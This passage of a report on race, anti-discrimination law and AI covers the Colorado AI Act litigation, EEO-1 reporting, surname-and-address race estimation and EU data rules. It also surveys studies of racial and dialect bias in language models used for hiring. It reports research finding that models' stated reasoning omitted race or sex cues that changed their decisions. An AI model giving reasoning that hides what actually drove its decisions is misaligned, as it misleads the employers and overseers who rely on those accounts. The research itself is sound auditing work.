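The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. It argued in its complaint that companies would have to monitor their systems for disparities and correct them, even if no court had found that they had broken the law, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". When it announced the move, the Justice Department (2026) said that both this requirement and the exemption violated the Equal Protection Clause.

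The objection to the duty of care is the same argument about incentives that the department later made against Title VII. It has the same weakness, because companies can often reduce a disparity without favouring anyone by race. The objection to the exemption is stronger, because the state expressly treated some uses of AI more leniently for having a racial aim. But the exemption applied only to widening the pool and not to choosing from it, and it could not excuse anything that federal law forbids.

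No court ruled on either argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that paused enforcement while xAI prepared a request for a preliminary injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises. The new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result. People can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the new law divides liability for violating them between developer and user according to fault.

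The suit is still open. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had until 11 June to request its injunction, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reported that a replacement law would start the 28-day period for doing so. The order can also be read to start that period only when the attorney general adopts final rules. The docket showed no such request by 16 November 2026, and its latest entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The order also bars the attorney general from enforcing the replacement law until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

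Judges have therefore never decided whether Colorado could require companies to prevent unintended racial gaps, whether a company that retrained its model to comply would have discriminated against anyone, or whether the state's diversity exemption was constitutional. The federal complaint challenges a duty that Colorado has since repealed, so a court may well dismiss it as moot.

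## Collecting racial data to test a system: American and European rules

To find a racial gap in its model's results, a company has to know or estimate the race of the people it scored. Many companies have never asked people their race, and American and European law often discourages them from asking.

### What American companies record

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report the answers to the government along with the outcome of each application. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender must record this information based on the applicant's appearance or surname.

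Outside mortgage lending, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to ask about the race of someone applying for credit, such as a car loan or a credit card, on the theory that a lender can't misuse information it doesn't have. A lender may collect the data for a self-test, which it can use only to check its own compliance. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to ask about the race of small-business owners who apply for credit, but regulators have repeatedly delayed and rewritten the rule. Researchers can compare mortgage approvals by race from public records, but a car lender that uses much the same software may not know its own approval rates by race.

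Employers have more freedom to collect racial data. Title VII does not stop them from inviting applicants to state their race on a separate form, and the Uniform Guidelines call for them to keep records of who applied and who was hired. Since 2023, a New York City law has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has calculated its results by race and sex within the past year. The auditor may not guess anyone's race. Lin (2026), in *Race-Conscious Data*, blames vague definitions for the law's slow progress.

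### The workforce reports

Since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees have also had to file the EEO-1 form with the EEOC each year. It shows how many people of each sex and racial group work in each of ten job categories, from senior executives to labourers and service workers. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the data typically cover 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers. In 2023 white men made up a third of that workforce and held 52.7% of the executive and senior management jobs.

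On 21 July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and similar reports by unions, schools, universities and local governments. The EEOC (2026) estimated that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year. Even if the EEO-1 accounted for the whole sum, that would be less than $6 for each of the 50 million workers in its data.

The agency's argument about cost is weaker than its argument from principle. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, objects to making every large employer sort its staff by race when nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. She believes that this encourages stereotyping and discrimination, and that it is in tension with what she calls Title VII's requirement that employment practices be "colorblind". The agency could still demand specific records when it investigates a complaint. Rachel Morrison of the Ethics and Public Policy Center,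 a conservative think tank, told the commissioners that they don't need the data and that the reports undermine the agency's mission. She repeats both points in *EPPC Comment on EEOC Removal of Reporting Requirements Proposed Rule* (2026).

Lucas's incentive argument is plausible, since an employer that reports its racial numbers every year may start hiring with those numbers in mind. But a group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel replied that there is little evidence that companies routinely use the data for quotas. Her reading of Title VII is harder to defend, because the statute does not use the word "colorblind" and nobody can apply its disparate impact provisions without counting people by race.

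Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, gave the example of Vallarta Food Enterprises, a Californian supermarket chain. The EEOC is investigating an allegation that the chain failed or refused to recruit, hire or promote people who are not Hispanic, and its EEO-1 data showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic. The example should trouble Lucas's supporters, because an agency that wants to protect every racial group equally needs such data to identify possible discrimination.

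The agency published the proposal on 23 July, held a hearing on 11 August and took written comments until 24 August. Civil rights organisations opposed it in the *Civil Rights Comment on EEO Data Collection Proposed Rule* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported that the agency could adopt a final rule later in the year. Until then, employers must still report. DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors that their separate record-keeping duties under the Uniform Guidelines would continue even if the rule changed. Large employers in California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City must file similar reports locally, according to the CHRO Association. Kotagal also warned that a future commission could bring the federal reports back, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

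Abolishing the EEO-1 would hinder the testing of hiring models less than either side suggests. The form counts employees, not applicants, so it can't show whether a model passes Black applicants less often than white ones. However, the EEOC would lose data that can help it decide which employers to investigate.

### Estimating race from a name and address

Auditors who have no racial data usually estimate it. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of the people who have a given surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given place. The rule is:

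P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and one of them lives in a place with 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents.

- Black: 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001
- White: 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025

The first number is four times the second, so the probability that this person is Black is 4/5, or 80%.

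That figure can be right even if the place is not mostly Black. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the place would have 8,000 Black and 10,000 white residents. Black people would make up about 44% of the place but only a sixth of the country, so the address, like the surname, makes it more likely that the person is Black, and the two together are stronger evidence than either alone.

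The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. It also depends on segregation, because if Black and white people lived in the same places in the same proportions, an address would not help distinguish between them.

### How the errors distort an audit

The estimates are often wrong about individuals. A 2014 study by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, which the car-finance industry paid for, tested the method on mortgage borrowers whose race was on record. With a cutoff of at least an 80% estimated probability of being Black, the method identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber (2023) found that the method was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas.

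An auditor can tolerate errors about individuals if the group averages are accurate. Their accuracy depends on how the company makes its decisions, as the hypothetical lender with two districts shows. District A has 800 Black and 200 white applicants, and District B has 200 Black and 800 white applicants. An auditor who has only addresses can count everyone in A as Black and everyone in B as white. Or she can count each applicant in A as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and use the reverse weights in B. The table gives the gap between white and Black approval rates, in percentage points, under three ways of deciding.

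| How the lender decides | True gap | Auditor's estimate: likeliest race | Auditor's estimate: split by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everyone in B and nobody in A | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Approves everyone with savings | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Approves every white applicant and no Black applicant | 100 | 60 | 36 |

Assigning people to their most likely race exaggerates the gap in the first row, because the address determines both the auditor's guess and the lender's decision. Dividing each person among the races by probability gives the correct gap in that row, but misses most of any gap between Black and white neighbours. The estimates fall furthest short in the last row, where the lender openly discriminates. Adding surnames would reduce the errors but not eliminate them.

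Real data show the same tendencies. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues used location to estimate race in a public set of mortgage applications. Assigning applicants to a race when its estimated probability passed a threshold generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied greatly with the threshold. Counting each applicant partly towards each race, in proportion to the probabilities, tended to understate it.

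An audit based on estimates can therefore find discrimination by a fair lender or miss it by an unfair one. Both problems matter in practice because federal regulators have brought cases based on such estimates. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest charges to minority borrowers, although nobody had recorded the borrowers' race. A careful auditor would report both figures and, where possible, check the method on a sample of people who have stated their race.

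Someone who wants to discriminate can use the same inference. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a London medical school that used a computer program to screen applicants in the 1980s. To reproduce the selectors' past decisions, the employee who designed the program gave negative weights to women and to "non-Caucasian" applicants. The program inferred who was non-Caucasian from names and birthplaces. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

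### Who should hold racial data?

Lin, a law professor, sorts the American positions on racial data into six groups:

- Liberal data guardians treat race as sensitive information and rely on consent, limits on use and other privacy rules.
- Race-conscious dignitarians judge a use of racial data by whether it reduces subordination, and want the people affected to have a say in it.
- Colour-blind regressives want institutions to stop acting on race. The most extreme of them would stop institutions from recording it at all.
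- Libertarians distrust government collection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has said that the federal government collects too much racial and ethnic data.
- Techno-authoritarians want to pool government data and use it for surveillance and social control.
- White nationalists deny racial inequality but make use of race when it supports claims of discrimination against white people.

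Lin relies on the labels for much of the argument. Calling principled opposition to racial classification "regressive" treats an open question as settled. The scheme is more useful for separating two objections that sound alike. One person may refuse to state her race because she thinks it should not matter, and another because she expects the government to use it against her.

The second fear is well founded. During the Second World War, American officials misused data from the 1940 census to find and intern Japanese Americans. Lin calls such government abuse the greatest threat in the field, and connects it with current contracts under which the software company Palantir helps the government track immigrants. A Black or Latino worker might want employers to be audited but not want her ethnicity in a federal database.

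Lin nevertheless favours collecting the data, with public oversight, because without data people cannot show that discrimination has occurred. An individual worker who alleges disparate treatment also often has to show how the employer treated comparable people of another race. In 2003, Californian voters rejected by 64% to 36% a ballot measure that would have stopped the state from collecting most racial data. Its supporters called it the Racial Privacy Initiative.

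Even opponents of racial preferences need racial data. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered changes that would make colleges disclose data on their applicants by race, so that it could check whether they were still giving preferences. If such data can help the government detect discrimination by colleges, it is hard to see why collecting it would only encourage discrimination by companies.

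Estimating people's race avoids having to ask them, but it takes away their choice about how to identify. The European Court of Human Rights has treated that choice as part of private life. Lin cites *Ciubotaru v. Moldova* (2010), in which a man wanted the authorities to record his ethnicity as Romanian instead of Moldovan. The court held that the state had a duty to respect how individuals identify themselves. A statistical audit that never attaches the estimate to a person's file intrudes much less than an official register.

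### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union's main law on racial discrimination is the Race Equality Directive of 2000. It covers employment, education, social protection, and goods and services including housing, and it binds private companies as well as governments. It bans direct discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. It also bans indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

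Under the American defence, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while under the European justification, the company has to show that its rule is necessary, which is difficult if a less discriminatory one would be enough.

The directive also allows, but does not require, member states to adopt "positive action", meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. Under American constitutional law, by contrast, disadvantage in society at large can't justify a racial preference. The EU's Court of Justice has limited positive action, mostly in cases about sex. Where women are under-represented, an employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man, but only if it considers his individual circumstances rather than preferring her automatically. A hiring model with a lower cut-off for one ethnic group would probably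 fail that test.

People who suspect that a model discriminates indirectly have to show its effect on a group, but they usually cannot see that effect. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses loans on its website. A rejected customer doesn't learn the reason or how the bank treated other applicants, and the bank may not know that its system has an unequal effect.

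Claimants have sometimes had to produce the statistics themselves. In *D.H. v. Czech Republic* (2007), Roma families complained to the European Court of Human Rights that schools in Ostrava sent their children to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. Their figures, largely from questionnaires to head teachers, showed that 50.3% of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The court accepted the figures as strong evidence and ruled for the families. A rejected loan applicant has no comparable source of data about how other applicants were treated.

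### Ethnic proxies at the Court of Justice

European judges can sometimes find discrimination without data on anyone's ethnicity, because a decision-maker can discriminate against a whole neighbourhood. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted the meters in a mainly Roma district on pylons about six or seven metres up, too high for customers to read. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering. The complainant, Anelia Nikolova, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma.

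The Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the directive because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but explained that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Signs of this included the company's past statements that Roma customers were mainly responsible for illegal connections, and its failure to offer evidence of the tampering, which it said everybody knew about. If the practice was only indirectly discriminatory, the Bulgarian court still had to consider whether the company could protect its network without insulting a whole district.

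A similar question arose from Denmark's public housing law. The authorities list areas where more than half the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants, if the area also does badly on at least two of four measures: employment, crime, education and income. After five years on the list, an area must cut its share of public family housing to 40%, and some tenants lose their homes. Areas with the same social problems but fewer non-Western residents do not face that requirement.

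Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded in February 2025 that this was direct discrimination. The court was more cautious in its ruling of 18 December 2025, holding that the law could be direct discrimination if the criterion depended on the ethnic origin of most residents and exposed them to a greater risk of losing their homes. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, and Denmark would have to show that its measures were proportionate to a legitimate aim such as integration. The Danish court had to apply these tests.

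Under *CHEZ*, whether a scoring model discriminates directly depends largely on why district affects the score. A lender that marks down a district because of its residents' ethnicity discriminates directly, even if it never records anyone's ethnicity. If training produced the penalty and nobody chose it for an ethnic reason, a claimant is safer alleging indirect discrimination, which again requires evidence about ethnic groups.

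### Data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes that evidence hard to collect. It prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. One is explicit consent, which an employer can rarely rely on because job applicants may not feel free to refuse. Another is a substantial public interest laid down in law. Estimating ethnicity from names may also be prohibited, because, as Lin notes, the Court of Justice has applied the rule to data that can reveal a protected trait even if the company did not mean to collect such data.

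National law can permit organisations to collect racial data. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, expressly allows organisations to process ethnic data to monitor equality, and many British employers do so.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a narrower permission. It lets developers of high-risk systems, which include most tools for hiring and for scoring borrowers, process ethnic and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary, and must meet several conditions:

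- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who has access.
- No other party receives it.
- The developer deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why it needed the data.

As first adopted, the permission covered developers but not the employers or banks that use their systems. This is a gap, because the same model can affect one employer's applicants differently from another's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users and to other AI systems. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to widen it but keep the test of strict necessity. They also agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring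 tools, from August 2026 to December 2027.

A developer that is permitted to use ethnicity data but has never recorded it still has to ask people or find someone who knows. Dutch auditors found a good solution in 2024. The Dutch student finance agency had used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The profile was based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked the students to records of where they and their parents were born. It gave the auditors only group totals, and the agency never received any student's background. The totals showed that the profile had selected students with a non-European background more often than others.

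### France

France comes closest to a colour-blind rule within Europe. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect ethnic statistics. It held that studies of diversity could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. French policy therefore directs extra help to poor districts and schools, much as Coleman Hughes recommends for America.

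The French rule restricts which categories researchers can use, but discrimination is still banned in France, as elsewhere in the EU. Researchers there use nationality, birthplace and parents' birthplace instead. These identify the children of immigrants fairly well, but they miss immigrants' grandchildren and Black citizens whose families come from French territories such as Martinique, though a landlord or recruiter may discriminate against these groups too.

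French investigators also rely on paired tests, sending out applications that differ only in the name or another sign of origin. French law has expressly accepted such tests as evidence since 2006. They suit automated systems well because an auditor can submit thousands of pairs at little cost and without using anyone's personal data.

But a paired test that changes only the name on a CV can detect only whether a hiring model responds to the name. If the model ignores names but penalises a postcode or an employment gap more common among North African applicants, both CVs in each pair will get the same score. To find that effect, an auditor has to compare pass rates between groups of real applicants. A New York auditor can do this using applicants' self-reported race, and a Dutch auditor may be able to get group totals from the statistics office. A French auditor would have to use parents'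 birthplace, if the employer or the state had recorded it and the law allowed its use.

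## Language models that are told to ignore race

The paired tests that French investigators use on employers also work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can give a language model a CV and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model works from text, so there is no race column to delete, but the text may include a name, college, address or dialect that suggests the applicant's race.

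Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and picks up racial stereotypes along the way. In the second stage, called alignment, developers use examples and human ratings to make it helpful and stop it from producing offensive statements. Colour-blindness can then mean four things:

- The developer trains the model not to make racist statements.
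- The employer tells the model to ignore race.
- The employer removes names and other racial cues from the text.
- The developer edits the numbers that represent race inside the model.

### Training against racist statements

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed the models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. One set contained 2,019 pairs of tweets, with both tweets in each pair having the same meaning. In two further tests, the tweet was the only evidence in an imaginary trial.

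| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Alignment did little to reduce the bias against the dialect. When the models were asked openly about African Americans, the words they associated with them had an average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of −0.2 for GPT-3 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5, which developers had trained with human feedback. The words associated with the dialect averaged about −1 in both models.

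No court would convict someone on the basis of a tweet, and dialect would probably count for less in a full case file. These models are also old, but newer studies still find the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two writers directly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found dialect bias in judgements related to housing, and the bias extended to Nigerian varieties of English. Alignment may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during alignment, often rate text in African American English lower.

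Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that alignment can even increase hidden bias. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. In explicit questions, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit questions, they asked it to pair the words itself.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
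| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the negative association (ideally 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word (chance is 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

They argue that the aligned model processes "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racism has no effect. In a smaller version of Llama 3, they found that the internal representation of the words resembled colour more than race. They then trained that version on 431 examples in which the words referred to race, and the stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%.

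This result may be less alarming than it seems, because revolvers are more often black than white. A model that treats "black" and "white" as colours may therefore pair "black" with revolvers for reasons unrelated to Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but an association that meets it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black job applicant.

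### Telling a model to ignore race

Instructions seemed at first to be a promising way to reduce discrimination by language models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had Claude 2.0 make decisions in 70 kinds of situation. In some situations, the model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or asking the model to consider how to avoid it, greatly reduced both effects.

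Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test with more realistic hiring prompts. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The instructions worked when the model was given a bare CV. But when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Adding details about Meta widened the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11.

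Removing the diversity language from Meta's description, which the researchers had suspected as a cause, made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the racial gap in three leading commercial models, but the top-10% rule brought it back. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, so an employer reading it would miss the problem.

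An instruction to be unbiased can also make a model overlook differences that matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote eight tests with 16,000 questions in total. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question in the first half asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to allow at an interview. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

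The researchers gave each model two scores. The first is the share of real differences that it recognises. The second is the share of the distinctions it draws that are correct. A model that distinguishes between groups on 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and on 200 where it should not, scores 60% on the first measure and 75% (600 of 800) on the second.

"Fairness through Difference Awareness" (2025) measures how often language models treat groups differently when they should, and how well they avoid doing so when they shouldn't. Ten models were tested in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the paper's own tests. More capable models did better at avoiding unwarranted differences in treatment, but not at treating groups differently when they should. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered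 the score for treating groups differently when that was correct. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation answered, after being given these instructions, that neither sex was.

Four of the eight tests depend on contested values. In one, the correct answer is that an occupation should make more effort to recruit an under-represented group, which a supporter of the colour-blind rule might reject. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and invite users to choose the tests whose values they share. Disagreement about values gives less reason to dismiss the errors on factual questions.

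These scores may understate how well the models can recognise differences between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they default to equal treatment when one question requires them both to identify a difference and to decide whether it matters. Splitting the question into those two steps improved the results of ten models on four sets of tests.

### Which groups newer models favour

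Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black candidates, whereas experiments on human employers usually find the opposite. Most audits published in 2026 also find a preference for Black candidates, but often with smaller gaps.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The table shows some of the results.

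| Model | Released | Gap in interview rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points in favour of white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American companies found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names.

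Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations and stated each candidate's race outright. Aligned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the ten models they could test both before and after alignment, alignment increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, from roughly 2% to 10%. It also made the models far more responsive to qualifications, which they had almost ignored before.

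The preference is often missing from these models' reasoning too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared among its stated reasons. In hiring, they found such a preference for Black candidates, of about 3 to 5 percentage points, in five of seven models.

Other results are less uniform. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit with more than 360,000 CVs in which models such as GPT-4o gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with American surnames and caste-linked Indian surnames, and found little or no overall bias. But one model scored the same weakened CV 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.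 The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the differences went both ways, so they are not evidence of caste bias. They do show that there can be large differences for individuals even when the average gap is near zero.

How an audit signals race may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a model's answers follow the race it infers more closely than the race the researchers meant to signal. An audit can therefore miss a bias if the model does not associate the chosen names with race. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, so their results may not hold for later releases.

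Recent models tend to treat applicants with recognisably Black names the same as white applicants or slightly better, but still judge writers of African American English more harshly. The same person could therefore be favoured because of their name and penalised because of their dialect.

A gap of 3 points would rarely fail the four-fifths rule, but at a large employer it could still be too big to attribute to chance. After *Ames*, white applicants can challenge it on the same terms as anyone else. They could rerun the model with a different name to show that the name changed the result, but to win a disparate treatment claim they would also have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

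### Removing the cues

Names are an obvious cue to race, so an employer can have software strip them from CVs before the model receives them. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that language models could identify American voters' race from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard method based on surnames and addresses.

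Removing names from CVs leaves other clues to an applicant's race. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 nameless CVs for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The CVs differed only in a section on interests and community activities, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the background 76% of the time. They always did so when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

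The clues hardly affected the models' assessments. On a 100-point scale, minority candidates' scores differed from Anglo candidates' by less than 0.13 points on average. Redaction failed to hide ethnicity, but the models showed almost no bias for it to remove. Because all the CVs were strong, most models shortlisted every candidate, so the test might have missed a bias that affects borderline applicants.

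Chen and Xiao also found that an audit can make models appear biased. When they forced the models to choose between two CVs, one comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection ratio of 0.39, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The models were mostly picking whichever CV came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent bias disappeared.

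### Editing race inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and revises them in a series of layers. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, much as north is a direction on a map. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove race from hiring decisions in four open models:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged its internal numbers for each group.
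2. They used the difference between the two averages, after rescaling it, as the race direction.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model processed a real CV, they moved its numbers to the midpoint, in every layer.

As a formula:

new numbers = old numbers − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

If Black candidates average 4 along the race direction and white candidates average 2, the edit sets everyone's value to 3. Pope and Sydnor's method for scoring models similarly gives everyone the average value of race. Both methods require examples labelled by race.

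The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a link to a historically Black college such as Morehouse, although the researchers had found the race direction without using colleges. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that only rents access to a commercial model usually can't make such an edit itself.

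The method may not work everywhere. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing a gender direction from models that recommend books and films made their recommendations for men and women differ more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing a concept does not guarantee fairness, because race can be entangled with information the task needs, and that incomplete erasure can give false reassurance.

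Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race from a model's internal numbers, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding race. These results are compatible because the models had different problems. The models in the hiring tests responded to a candidate's race when it should not have mattered, while the aligned model in the word-pairing tests failed to treat an ambiguous word as racial.

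Colour-blindness does not always help minority applicants. If a model favours Black candidates, an edit that makes it ignore race takes away their advantage, just as removing names would have reduced the number of women shortlisted in the Australian experiment.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that sets two requirements for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for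 them or can readily see them.

The order defines DEI in AI broadly, to include racial discrimination, distorting facts about race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and must also make existing contracts comply, GovExec (2025) reported. Companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

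The order does not regulate private use. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. But the government is a very large customer, and companies may change their models for everyone to sell to it. Experts quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) worried about these wider effects.

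The order and its critics cite some of the same failures. The order cites a model that changed the race of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in images. Wang, Phan and colleagues begin with a similar case, in which Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. The order attributes such failures to DEI, while Wang, Phan and colleagues attribute them to developers' habit of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. If they are right, a model that always treats groups alike can fail the truth-seeking requirement, as the models did when they denied that women were over-represented in an occupation.

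The order's list of ideological concepts creates a similar conflict. The term "systemic racism" covers claims that researchers can test, although it can also be a political slogan. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite experiments in which equally qualified Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses from human employers. A developer that trained its model to avoid such findings would make it less truthful. The order's ban on racial discrimination is easier to defend and would presumably cover a hiring model that favours Black names, but a test for political bias would probably not detect that preference.

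### How far the comparison with people goes

Sun and colleagues liken the aligned model to people who avoid noticing race, though they warn against treating the model as human. The comparison holds in one important respect, because in both cases silence about race does not show that race had no influence. This was true of the hiring models' written reasoning, and people's explanations of their own decisions can be just as incomplete. For both models and people, redaction works only if there is a bias to remove and race cannot easily be guessed.

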